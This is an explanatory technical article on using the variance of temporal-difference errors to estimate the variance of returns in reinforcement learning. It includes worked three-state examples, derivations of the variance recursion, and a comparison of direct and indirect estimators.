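# Variance of the temporal-difference error as a measure of value uncertainty and risk in reinforcement learning

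## Returns, values and temporal-difference errors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. In much of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects that estimate at every step by comparing it with a slightly later one based on more information. The difference between the two is the temporal-difference error. The average error shows whether an estimate is too high or too low, while the spread of the errors indicates how far the reward the agent actually receives is likely to differ from the estimate. Researchers have used that spread to measure risk, to judge how much an agent still has to learn, and to train agents to avoid situations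 where future reward varies a lot.

### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes it as a loop. At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ, which describes its present situation, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number, and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is the battery's charge, high or low. The actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

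A policy specifies the probability that the agent takes each available action in each state. For example, when its battery is low, a robot might always search under one policy but recharge half the time under another.

A state has the Markov property if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. This requirement matters for any measure of spread. If the robot's battery fails more often in the cold and the state leaves out the temperature, the failures will look more random than they are.

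What the agent tries to make large is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes on the next step, as 9 if it comes one step after that, and as 8.1 after one more. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when the process never ends. The return also has a recursive form, on which nearly everything below depends:

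Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Two runs from the same state under the same policy can give different returns, because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from it under a fixed policy, that is, the average over all the ways things could go, each weighted by its probability. Taking the average of both sides of the recursion gives the Bellman equation:

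v(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

Here E means "the expected value of" and the bar means "given that". The value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. A terminal state, where an episode ends, has value zero. The agent does not know v, so it uses an estimate, V.

The variance of a random quantity X measures how widely it scatters around its mean:

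Var[X] = E[(X − E[X])²] = E[X²] − (E[X])²

Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as X.

### A three-state example

A three-state process with a fixed policy and a discount factor of 0.9 is enough to illustrate all of these quantities.

- State A pays 0 and leads with equal chance to B or to C.
- State B pays +10 or −10 with equal chance, and the episode ends.
- State C pays 4, and the episode ends.

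The values come from working backwards. From B the expected reward is ½(10) + ½(−10), so v(B) = 0. From C the reward is certain, so v(C) = 4. From A there is no immediate reward, and the next state is worth 0 half the time and 4 half the time:

v(A) = 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 4) = 1.8

Averaging the possible returns from A also gives 1.8, though no single episode returns that amount. An episode through C has probability one half and returns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. An episode through B returns either 9 or −9, each with an overall probability of one quarter.

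### The temporal-difference error and the TD(0) update

An obvious way to learn v(A) is to run many episodes and average the returns. Monte Carlo methods do this, but they cannot update their estimates until an episode ends. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal theory of the alternative, temporal-difference learning, which Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used in 1959. Sutton gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises its predictions for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday's weather.

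In a Markov decision process the later prediction also has to count the reward collected on the way. The TD error is therefore

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

or reward, plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the present one. The simplest learning rule, TD(0), moves the estimate a fraction α of the way along the error:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

The fraction α is the step size.

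Sutton and Barto illustrate TD errors with a drive home from the office, using minutes as the reward and no discounting. The driver leaves expecting a trip of 30 minutes. It is raining by the time he reaches the car, and the predicted total rises to 40. The highway is clear and the total drops to 35, then a slow truck pushes it back to 40, and he gets home after 43. The TD errors are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. Some of the error comes from chance events, such as the rain and the truck, and some may come from the driver's poor judgement about traffic. One drive is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

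Now for one update in the running example. Suppose the agent already has the right estimates for B and C, V(B) = 0 and V(C) = 4, but has V(A) = 1, which is too low. The step size is 0.1. The agent starts in A, collects 0 and lands in C:

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6

V(A) ← 1 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 1.26

The estimate has moved towards 1.8. Had the agent landed in B instead, the error would have been 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, and V(A) would have dropped to 0.9, further from the true value. Single updates can easily go the wrong way, but the method works because the estimate follows the average error over many visits. Here the average is ½(2.6) + ½(−1) = 0.8, so the estimate tends to rise. The average TD error in a state is called the Bellman error.

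When V(A) reaches 1.8 the push disappears. The two possible errors at A are then

- on landing in B: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1.8 = −1.8
- on landing in C: 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 1.8 = +1.8

and they average to zero. The same holds in general, and the reason is the Bellman equation. If V equals v everywhere, then the expected value of Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) is exactly V(Sₜ), so the expected TD error is zero in every state. But the equation constrains only the expectation. A single transition still brings good news or bad news about the rest of the episode, and no amount of further learning will make the coin at A land the same way every time.

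| State | Value | TD errors once the values are right | Average error | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | −1.8 or +1.8 | 0 | 3.24 |
| B | 0 | −10 or +10 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the one-step variance, the variance of the TD error in a single state. With correct values it equals the mean squared error, because the mean is zero. With incorrect values the two can differ. In the worked update, where V(A) was 1, the errors 2.6 and −1 had a mean square of 3.88, made up of a variance of 3.24 and a squared Bellman error of 0.64. A wrong estimate for the present state shifts all its errors by the same amount, which doesn't change their variance. Wrong estimates for the next states can change it. If the agent starts with V = 0 everywhere, the TD error on its first step out of A is zero whether it goes to B or C, because its estimates for them are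 still the same. The error at C is also zero when the values are correct, so an error of zero doesn't show whether the agent's estimates are right.

A constant step size also keeps the estimates changing. If V(A) is exactly 1.8 and α = 0.1, the next visit changes it to 1.62 or 1.98. Sutton and Barto report that, for a fixed policy, TD(0) converges to the true values with probability 1 if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, but only in the mean if the step size is constant and small enough.

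Choosing the estimates that minimise the mean squared TD error can give wrong values, as Sutton and Barto show with an example much like the one above. Their state A leads with equal chance to B, which gives a reward of 1, or to C, which gives 0, with no discounting. The true values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 0, and they leave an error of ±½ at A. The estimates that minimise the squared error put B at ¾ and C at ¼. Every error is then ¼ in size, and the mean square over the two steps falls from 1/8 to 1/16, but two of the three values are wrong. Doing the same in the running example would raise V(B) from 0 to about 0.90 and lower V(C) from 4 to about 3.10. The errors at A would shrink from 1.8 to about 0.99, but the agent would overvalue the gamble at B. Small TD errors alone therefore do not show that the estimates are good, and a good learner should leave in place the part of the error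 that comes from the environment.

### Whose policy, and how the agent stores its estimates

The methods described so far are on-policy, meaning that the agent learns about the policy it is following. Off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy, the target, from experience generated by a different policy. It usually weights each sample by how much more likely it was under the target policy. This lets an agent learn from a record of a human expert's actions, for example, but the weights can be large, and off-policy estimates often vary more and converge more slowly than on-policy ones.

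The example also assumed tabular learning, in which each state has its own table entry and updating one entry doesn't change the others. Most practical problems have far too many states for a table. Function approximation instead computes V(s) with a formula or neural network that has a limited set of adjustable weights, so each update changes the estimates for many states. The approximation generally cannot match v in every state, so some Bellman error remains however long the agent trains, and the average TD error in a given state may not be zero. Results about the spread of TD errors that assume exact values therefore hold only approximately with function approximation.

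### Why the mean is not enough

We can add to the example a state D that always gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. D and B both have value 0, so an agent that compares states by value alone has no reason to prefer D, even though B leads to a loss of 10 half of the time and D never leads to a loss. More data will not help, since a perfect estimate of v(B) is still 0. The states differ in the variance of their returns, which is 100 at B (a standard deviation of 10) and 0 at D. If the agent or the people relying on it cannot tolerate a loss of 10, the value function leaves out the information needed to avoid one. This is why there is interest in learning the variance of the return for each state as well as its value.

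In *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2016) argue that the variance of the return (their "reward-to-go") is worth estimating when the policy is already fixed. They point out that variance is a common measure of uncertainty in finance, process control and clinical decisions. In their test problem, pricing stock options, it revealed features of a policy that the value function did not show. It can also help someone choose among a few ready-made policies, such as competing investment funds, when they cannot build a better one. Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues, in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance*, add that an agent can use a variance estimate during learning to set how much it explores or to tune the parameters of its updates.

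The one-step variances in the table have to be combined to give that second number. At A the TD error is at most 1.8 in size, with a variance of 3.24, while the returns from A range from −9 to 9. Most of what can go wrong after A happens a step later, at B, so a measure of risk at A has to add up the discounted one-step variances from A onward.

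## How the variance of the return is built from temporal-difference errors

When the value estimates are exact, one short rule combines the one-step variances into the variance of the whole return:

σ²(s) = E[δₜ² + γ²σ²(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

The variance of the return from a state equals the expected squared TD error at that state plus γ² times the expected return variance of the next state, where γ is the discount factor. This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with the squared TD error in place of the reward and γ² in place of γ. The proof relies on exact values and the Markov property, and real agents often have neither.

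### The squared error in a single state

As in the worked update at A, the mean squared TD error in any state s is the one-step variance plus the squared Bellman error, provided the agent's estimates are held fixed:

E[δ² | s] = Var[δ | s] + (E[δ | s])²

The one-step variance comes entirely from the target, Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁), because V(s) is fixed. Both the reward and the next state can be random. At B, the episode always ends after one step, so all of the one-step variance comes from the reward. At A, the reward is always 0, so the entire one-step variance of 3.24 comes from the random transition to B or C.

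For state values, the agent's own choice of action can also add variance. Suppose the agent has two actions in A. One always leads to C, the other leads to B or C with equal chance, and the policy picks each action half the time. The target is then 3.6 with probability ¾ and 0 with probability ¼, which makes the value of A 2.7 and the one-step variance 2.43. A standard identity, the conditional-variance formula, splits this up:

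Var(X) = Var[E(X | Y)] + E[Var(X | Y)]

Let X be the target and Y the action. The mean targets for the two actions are 3.6 and 1.8, and the variance between them is 0.81. The variances within each action are 0 and 3.24, which average 1.62. So a third of the one-step variance at A comes from the policy's 50/50 choice of action, and the agent could remove it by always choosing the same action. Some agents estimate a separate value for each action in a state. Their TD errors start from a given action, so their variance doesn't include the 0.81, although a random choice of the *next* action can still add variance if the target depends on it.

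### From one step to the whole return

Now assume the values are exact. The return differs from its expected value by

Gₜ − v(Sₜ) = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ − v(Sₜ)

Adding and subtracting γv(Sₜ₊₁) on the right gives

Gₜ − v(Sₜ) = [Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) − v(Sₜ)] + γ[Gₜ₊₁ − v(Sₜ₊₁)]

The first bracket is the TD error. If D stands for the deviation of a return from its value, the equation becomes

Dₜ = δₜ + γDₜ₊₁

and squaring it gives

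Dₜ² = δₜ² + 2γδₜDₜ₊₁ + γ²Dₜ₊₁²

We now take the expected value of both sides, given that the agent is in s. The left side, Dₜ², becomes σ²(s) by definition. On the right, γ²Dₜ₊₁² becomes γ²E[σ²(Sₜ₊₁)], because the average of Dₜ₊₁² for any particular next state is that state's return variance. The result is the recursion, apart from the cross term 2γδₜDₜ₊₁.

Bennett (2021), in *Estimating Variance of Returns using Temporal Difference Methods*, explains why the cross term disappears. Once the agent has acted, received its reward and reached a particular next state, δₜ is known and only Dₜ₊₁ is still random. By the Markov property, the distribution of Dₜ₊₁ then depends only on that next state. The mean of Dₜ₊₁ is zero because v(Sₜ₊₁) is the mean return from that state. The cross term therefore averages to zero after every possible transition, and so overall.

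The argument does not need δₜ and Dₜ₊₁ to be independent, and usually they aren't. In the running example, an error of −1.8 at A means the agent has landed in B and is about to win or lose 10, while an error of +1.8 means it has landed in C, where the rest of the return is certain. The likely size of the later deviation depends on the earlier error, but its mean is zero in both cases.

Applying the recursion to itself over and over turns it into a sum:

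σ²(s) = E[δₜ² + γ²δₜ₊₁² + γ⁴δₜ₊₂² + … | Sₜ = s]

Bennett calls the sum inside the brackets the δ²-return.

The variances of the rewards do not add up in this way. Suppose a process pays +10 or −10 on the flip of a coin and reverses the payment on the next step, with no discounting. Each reward has a variance of 100, yet the return is always 0. If the state records the result of the flip, the TD errors are also always 0, so their variances correctly sum to 0. After a win of 10, the next state has value −10, so the first error is 10 + (−10) − 0 = 0. The second error is −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0. The value of the next state already includes everything predictable about later rewards, so a TD error contains only what the agent could not have expected one step earlier.

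### The squared discount

The discount is squared because multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. With a discount of 0.9, a gamble of ±10 that is one step away counts as ±9 now, so its variance is 0.9² × 100 = 81.

Variance is discounted by γ² per step and value by γ, so distant risk fades faster than distant reward. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 1 per step gives a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, while a constant one-step variance of 1 gives a return variance of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50. The effective horizon of the variance estimate is therefore about half that of the value estimate.

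This also depends on treating γ as a factor that shrinks later rewards. People sometimes interpret it instead as the probability that the process survives another step. Both interpretations give the same expected return, but *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves that the variance is smaller when the discount multiplies the rewards than when it represents random stopping. In the running example, suppose that the rewards at B and C count in full but the episode ends after A with probability 0.1. The value of A is still 1.8, but the variance of its return is 48.96, compared with 43.74 under ordinary discounting. If γ is set to 0.9 because a robot breaks down on one step in ten, the usual formulas give the right mean but too small a variance.

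### The variance at A

States B and C end the episode, so their return variances are just their one-step variances, 100 and 0. At A the recursion gives

σ²(A) = 3.24 + 0.81 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 0) = 3.24 + 40.5 = 43.74

which is a standard deviation of about 6.6. Listing every possible episode gives the same number.

| Episode from A | Probability | TD error at A | Next TD error | Return | Return minus 1.8 | Squared |
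|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then +10 | ¼ | −1.8 | +10 | 9 | 7.2 | 51.84 |
| B, then −10 | ¼ | −1.8 | −10 | −9 | −10.8 | 116.64 |
| C, then 4 | ½ | +1.8 | 0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.24 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 12.96 + 29.16 + 1.62 = 43.74. In each row, the deviation of the return equals the TD error at A plus 0.9 times the next TD error. In the top row, for example, it is −1.8 + 9 = 7.2. The cross terms of the two episodes through B cancel because the error of −1.8 at A is followed by a gain in one episode and an equally large and likely loss in the other.

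The TD error at A contributes only about 7% of the return variance there, and it would contribute nothing if the reward at C were 0 instead of 4. A, B and C would then all have value 0, and the TD error at A would be 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 on every visit. But half of all episodes would still go through B and return 9 or −9, so the return variance at A would be 40.5. An agent that looked only at its TD errors in A could not distinguish A from a state whose return is always 0. This is a problem for methods that judge a state only by its next TD error, such as some measures of controllability.

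A state's return variance is never smaller than its one-step variance, because the discounted variance of the next state can't be negative. With exact values, large TD errors in a state therefore mean that its returns vary a lot, but its returns can also vary a lot when its TD errors are small.

### Where the result comes from

The standard source is Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. The formal theory of temporal-difference learning was still six years away, so the formula contains no TD errors. In the notation used here, it is

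σ²(s) = θ(s) + γ²E[σ²(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

with θ(s) = E[(Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁))² | Sₜ = s] − v(s)²

The quantity θ(s) is the mean square of the target minus the square of its mean, which is the target's variance. When the values are exact, this variance equals the mean squared TD error.

Sobel also credits Daniel Heyman with observing that the result can be proved from the conditional-variance formula. This time X is the return and Y is the next state. The variance of the return is then the variance of the expected return given the next state, plus the average variance that remains once the next state is known. At A, these are 3.24 and 40.5.

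Since nothing ever leads back to A, the example can be worked backwards from the end. Many processes do return to earlier states, and then the recursion becomes a set of simultaneous linear equations with one unknown per state. Sobel gives a small case with γ = 0.5. In a waiting state that pays nothing, there is a 0.2 chance each period of moving to a state that pays 10 for ever, which is worth 20. Otherwise the process stays where it is. The waiting state has a value of 10/3. Its TD error is 6.67 when the move comes and −1.67 when it doesn't, and the mean square is 11.11. Because the process stays put with probability 0.8, the unknown variance appears on both sides:

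σ² = 11.11 + 0.25 × 0.8 × σ²

so σ² = 13.89. There is also a safe action in this state, worth exactly 3, with no variance at all. By value alone waiting is slightly better, at 3.33, but it has a standard deviation of about 3.7.

Sobel's article describes the formula as very similar to a 1960 result by Kemeny and Snell on how long a Markov chain takes to reach a given state, and to formulas in Platzman's 1978 lecture notes. Mandl (1971), in *On the Variance in Controlled Markov Chains*, had also published a recursion for the mean squared reward that a process collects before it first enters a chosen set of states. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance.

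The version with TD errors came later. Munos and Moore (1999), in *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, defined a state's variance as the spread of the future rewards whose mean is the value function, and used it to decide which regions of a control problem to divide into finer states. Bennett credits them with observing that the variance can be written in terms of TD errors. Sherstan and colleagues later stated the recursion in the form given at the start of this section and proved it for discount factors that differ from state to state. They assume that the process reaches a state with a discount below 1 in a finite number of steps, since otherwise the sum of squared errors could grow forever.

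The recursion gives the variance the form of a standard return by using the value function, which appears inside δ. Bennett, Zaheer and colleagues (2019) write in *Incrementally Learning Functions of the Return* that the variance cannot take this form, which is true if the "reward" has to come from the environment alone. Once v is known, the equation is linear in σ² and no harder to solve than the ordinary Bellman equation. While the agent is still learning v, however, the squared error contains products of unknown values, so the joint problem is nonlinear. Bennett notes that Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor saw this nonlinearity as the difficulty with the approach, because it makes a learning algorithm much harder to analyse.

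### When the values are wrong

An agent has only its estimates V, so the recursion it can actually compute is

U(s) = E[δₜ² + γ²U(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

where δ comes from V instead of v. U is the same as σ² if V is exact.

Suppose that V(A) = 0 while the other estimates are right. The TD error at A is 0 on landing in B and 3.6 on landing in C, with a mean square of 6.48. The recursion gives U(A) = 6.48 + 40.5 = 46.98, which is higher than the true variance by 3.24, the squared value error (1.8²). This happens because U(A) measures the mean squared distance of the returns from 0, but their mean is 1.8. The mean squared distance from any point equals the variance plus the squared distance between that point and the mean.

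A wrong value in the *next* state can make the result either too low or too high. Suppose V(A) stays at its true 1.8, but the agent overvalues the gamble at B by 1. The mean squared error at B rises from 100 to 101. At A, though, moving to B now produces a smaller negative error, so the mean squared error falls from 3.24 to 2.025, and the result, 42.93, is too low. If the agent instead undervalues B by 1, the mean squared errors at both states rise, and the result, 46.17, is too high.

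| Estimates | Mean squared error at A | U(A) | Difference from 43.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exact | 3.24 | 43.74 | 0 |
| V(A) = 0 | 6.48 | 46.98 | +3.24 |
| V(B) = 1 | 2.025 | 42.93 | −0.81 |
| V(B) = −1 | 5.265 | 46.17 | +2.43 |

When B's value is wrong, the cross term no longer vanishes, because the mean deviation after arriving in B is not zero. Collecting all such terms along an episode gives an exact account of the error:

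σ²(s) = U(s) − (V(s) − v(s))² + 2K(s)

K(s) = E[γδₜ(v(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ₊₁)) + γ³δₜ₊₁(v(Sₜ₊₂) − V(Sₜ₊₂)) + … | Sₜ = s]

K multiplies each TD error by the value error in the state that follows it. Theorem 2 of Sherstan and colleagues bounds the error of the variance estimate. If ε(s) is at least as large as both the squared value error (V(s) − v(s))² and the absolute value of K(s), then U(s) is within 3ε(s) of the true variance. The squared value error contributes at most ε(s), and the 2K(s) term contributes at most 2ε(s).

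Sherstan and colleagues describe the resulting error as proportional to the squared value error plus accumulated errors from later states. The accumulated errors matter as much as the squared value error. In the last row of the table, V(A) is exactly right, so the squared value error at A is zero, but the estimate is still off by 2.43. The theorem covers this case only because K(A) is −1.215, which forces ε up to 1.215 and gives a bound of 3.645. Using the bound requires knowing how large K is, which depends on the true values that the agent is trying to learn. They expect K to stay small when the value errors are small, since its terms are discounted and can cancel, but they say that the effect of the accumulated error needs more work.

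An earlier version of the theorem, in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues, 2018), put a condition only on the cross term for the next step. The later version puts a condition on the whole sum, and the paper's acknowledgements credit Hossein Aboutalebi with finding an error in the original proof.

On average, random value errors tend to push the variance estimate up. The values +1 and −1 at B give estimates of 42.93 and 46.17, whose mean of 44.55 is above the true variance of 43.74. Sherstan and colleagues ran an experiment in which they added random errors to the true values and held those errors fixed. The variance estimates built from squared TD errors also tended to be too high.

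False variance is easiest to see in a deterministic environment. Suppose that A always leads to C and C always pays 4. Every episode from A returns 3.6, and the true variance is 0 at every state. An agent that starts with all its estimates at 0 has a TD error of 0 at A and 4 at C. The recursion gives U(C) = 16 and U(A) = 0.81 × 16 = 12.96. This estimated variance comes entirely from inaccurate value estimates, and it disappears once the agent has learned the values. Until then, the squared errors can't be distinguished from those of a risky state.

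The same value errors affect other variance formulas differently. Bennett compares the TD-error recursion with Sobel's formula and with the plain definition, mean squared return minus squared value. All three agree when the values are exact. But suppose V(A) is 7, which is 5.2 too high, and everything else is right. The mean squared return from A is 46.98, so subtracting the squared estimate of 49 gives an impossible variance of −2.02. Sobel's formula gives the same result. The recursion built on squared TD errors gives 70.78, which is also a poor estimate, too high by the squared value error of 5.2² = 27.04, but it can never be negative because it is a sum of squares.

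### What the recursion measures if the values stay wrong

Agents that use function approximation may never reach the true values, so Bennett asks what the δ²-return represents in that case. The starting point is an identity that holds for any fixed estimates, right or wrong:

Gₜ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + γ²δₜ₊₂ + …

In the discounted sum of temporal-difference errors, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the return minus V(Sₜ). Given Sₜ = s, the mean of this sum is the value error, v(s) − V(s). Its mean square, called the mean squared return error, is the return variance plus the squared value error. The δ²-return adds the squares of the individual terms but omits the products between them, so it equals the mean squared return error only if those products average to zero.

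To put the products back, the agent would need an estimate of its own value errors. Bennett shows that, with a linear approximation, it can't learn one from the features it already uses. If it tries after it has finished learning its values, it will estimate an error of zero in every state, because any pattern in the errors that those features could express would already have been used to correct the values. Bennett therefore prefers to read the δ²-return as the "variance of the MDP as experienced by the agent", where MDP stands for Markov decision process.

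The recursion can give the wrong variance when different states look the same to the agent. Suppose the coin again pays ±10 and reverses the payment on the next step, but the agent cannot see how it fell. The states after a win and a loss then look the same, so the agent gives them one value, and the best single value is 0. The first TD error is +10 or −10, and the second is the opposite. Each has a mean of zero and a mean square of 100, so the recursion gives a variance of 200, even though the return is always 0.

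The derivation fails at the cross-term step. A first error of +10 guarantees a second error of −10, but the state the agent observes contains no information about the first error. The figure of 200 is the correct variance for a process with two independent coins, and this process looks the same to an observer who can't connect the second payment with the first. More training won't help, since the agent's values are already correct averages for everything it can observe.

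The agent can also underestimate the variance. If the second payment repeats the first, the return is +20 or −20 and its variance is 400, but the agent still arrives at 200. This is probably the more dangerous error for anyone worried about risk. For example, a can-collecting robot whose state leaves out the temperature may have one battery failure after another on a cold day. The recursion averages the robot's squared TD errors over warm and cold days and treats the failures as unrelated, so it underestimates how bad a day can get. Sherstan and colleagues deliberately kept such errors out of most of their experiments by using small problems in which every state has its own table entry.

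If the state records the first payment, the recursion gives the correct variance. After a win of 10, the next state has value 10, so the first TD error is 10 + 10 − 0 = 20. After a loss, the first error is −20. The second error is 0 either way. The mean squared TD error at the start is 400, which is the variance of the return.

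## Learning the variance of the return from experience

Solving the recursion for σ² exactly requires the true values and every transition probability, but a learning agent observes only states and rewards, one step at a time. The agent could still estimate the variance by running many episodes from one state and taking the sample variance of their returns. Tamar and colleagues describe this Monte Carlo approach as the state of the art for large problems when they wrote. It needs a lot of data because each state requires its own set of complete episodes. TD methods avoid most of this sampling by reusing what the agent has already learned about later states, as TD(0) does for values.

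Indirect methods for learning the variance of the return estimate the mean squared return and subtract the squared value, while direct methods learn the variance from squared TD errors. Both run alongside an ordinary value learner. With a table entry for every state, both have the same correct answer once the values are exact, but they differ while the agent is still learning or when its values stay wrong.

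### The indirect estimator

Let R, S′ and G′ be the reward, state and return one step later. Squaring G = R + γG′ gives

G² = R² + 2γRG′ + γ²G′²

Given the next state, the average of G′ is v(S′), whatever the reward was. So the mean squared return M satisfies

M(s) = E[R² + 2γRv(S′) + γ²M(S′) | S = s]

This is a Bellman equation with an unusual reward, R² + 2γRv(S′), and a discount of γ². An agent can therefore learn M as it would learn a value, using its estimate V in place of v:

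M(S) ← M(S) + ᾱ[R² + 2γRV(S′) + γ²M(S′) − M(S)]

variance estimate = M(S) − V(S)²

The step size ᾱ can differ from the value learner's step size α. In the running example, the true figures are M(B) = 100, M(C) = 16 and M(A) = 0.81 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 16) = 46.98. Subtracting 1.8² = 3.24 from M(A) gives 43.74, as before.

Sobel gave the equation for M in 1982. Tamar and colleagues turned it into learning algorithms in a 2013 conference paper and a longer 2016 article. The approach appealed to them because the equations for V and M contain no products of unknowns, so the two can be treated as one large linear problem and much of the theory of ordinary TD learning carries over. In 2016, White and White extended the method to a wider range of returns and to off-policy data, and called it VTD.

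### The direct estimator

The direct estimator applies TD(0) to the recursion for σ². It takes the TD error of the value learner, squares it, and hands it to a second TD learner as the reward, with γ² as the discount:

U(S) ← U(S) + ᾱ[δ² + γ²U(S′) − U(S)]

U is already the variance estimate, so there is nothing to subtract at the end. Bennett estimates that the method takes roughly twice the time and memory of learning the values alone.

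In 2001, Sato, Kimura and Kobayashi published an algorithm that Sherstan and colleagues recognise as the simplest case of this method, with a fixed discount and on-policy data. Sakaguchi and Takano used the same rule in 2004 but treated the second learner's discount as a free parameter, so the result is the variance of the return only when that discount is γ². If the second learner used 0.9 instead of 0.81 in the running example, its estimate for state A would converge to 3.24 + 0.9 × 50 = 48.24. In 2012, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor proposed a direct method that made updates only at the end of each episode. Sherstan and colleagues generalised the step-by-step version in 2018 and called it Direct Variance TD, or DVTD.

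### One update of each

Suppose the agent has the exact values and keeps them fixed, but its estimates U and M are 0 everywhere. The step size ᾱ is 0.1. The agent starts in A, receives no reward and moves to C.

The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 1.8 = 1.8, and its square is 3.24. The direct estimate becomes

U(A) ← 0 + 0.1 × (3.24 + 0.81 × 0 − 0) = 0.324

This is far below 43.74, but it has moved in the right direction. For the indirect estimator, the reward is 0 and M(C) is still 0, so the whole target is 0:

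M(A) ← 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0 + 0.81 × 0 − 0) = 0

variance estimate = 0 − 1.8² = −3.24

A variance cannot be negative, but the next step of the episode produces an even lower estimate. The reward at C is 4, which raises M(C) to 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. Subtracting the squared value, 16, gives a variance estimate of −14.4, when the true variance at C is 0. The indirect estimate needs 27 visits to C to come within 1 of the true variance. The direct estimate is correct from the start because every TD error at C is 0. The two methods are identical at B, where the value is 0 and the indirect method therefore subtracts nothing.

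Part of this comes from an unfair start. An agent that knows V could begin with M = V², so that the indirect variance estimates also start at 0. The move from A to C would then raise the estimate at A to 0.972, and a move to B would lower it to −0.324. Their average is 0.324, the same as the direct update. The better start therefore removes the bias of the first step, but single steps can still push the estimate below zero. The direct estimate can't go below zero in the tabular case, because each update is a weighted average of the old estimate and a target that contains only squares and earlier estimates, none of them negative.

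### λ-returns

Many TD learners do not aim at the one-step target R + γV(S′) or at the full return, but at a blend of the two. The λ-return makes the blend at every step:

Gλ = R + γ[(1 − λ)V(S′) + λGλ′]

The λ-return equals the ordinary return when λ = 1 and the one-step target when λ = 0. For values in between, the learner relies partly on its own estimate of future value, which reduces the noise in the target but introduces bias if the estimate is wrong. Algorithms implement the λ-return with eligibility traces, which keep a fading record of recently visited states so that one TD error can correct the estimates for all of them.

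The variance of the λ-return measures how noisy the learner's targets are. To estimate it, the direct estimator only needs the second learner's discount changed from γ² to γ²λ². Bennett proves that this gives the correct variance when the values are exact. In the running example, the variance at A is then 3.24 + 40.5λ², which rises from the one-step variance of 3.24 at λ = 0 to 36.05 at λ = 0.9 and to 43.74, the variance of the full return, at λ = 1. VTD handles λ-returns too, but its reward must also include the blended value estimates.

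The parameter λ defines the return whose variance the agent estimates, while the trace decay is what either learner uses to speed up its updates. Sherstan and colleagues stress that the agent can choose λ and the trace decay independently.

### Off-policy data

Off-policy learning usually weights each sample by the importance ratio ρ, which is the probability of the chosen action under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy the agent follows. "The variance" can then refer to two different quantities, which Sherstan and colleagues treat as separate problems.

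In the earlier version of state A with two actions, the first action always leads to C and the second leads to B or C with equal chance. The agent again picks each action half the time, but the target policy always picks the first. Under the target policy every episode returns 3.6, so the variance of the return is 0. To estimate this variance from the agent's data, both learners leave δ² and the discount unchanged and weight each update by ρ, which is 2 for the first action and 0 for the second.

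The other quantity is the variance of the reweighted return, in which ρ multiplies the rewards. That return is 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is correct at 3.6, but its variance is 12.96. This variance measures how noisy off-policy learning will be, not the risk of the target policy. The direct estimator learns this variance from the reward (ρδ + (ρ − 1)V(S))² with discount γ²ρ². With V(A) = 3.6, that reward is 12.96 whichever action the agent takes.

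Anyone using an off-policy variance to measure risk should check which of the two variances it is. In this example, a perfectly safe policy would look risky only because a different policy generated the data.

### Step sizes, and why they matter more for the indirect method

Sherstan and colleagues ran the main comparison of the two families, with VTD as the indirect method. Their simplest test was a chain of four states and an end state. The agent always moves right, and each reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. They estimated the variance of the λ-return with λ = 0.9 and averaged the results over 30 runs.

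With a step size of 0.001 for every learner, the two methods behaved alike. With 0.01 for the values and 0.001 for the other learner, the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct variance, while VTD's first fell well below zero because the values rose quickly and the second moment lagged behind, as in the worked update above. With the step sizes swapped, both methods overshot, VTD by more. Whenever the step sizes differed, VTD's estimates also varied more from run to run, even when the experimenters fixed the values at the correct numbers.

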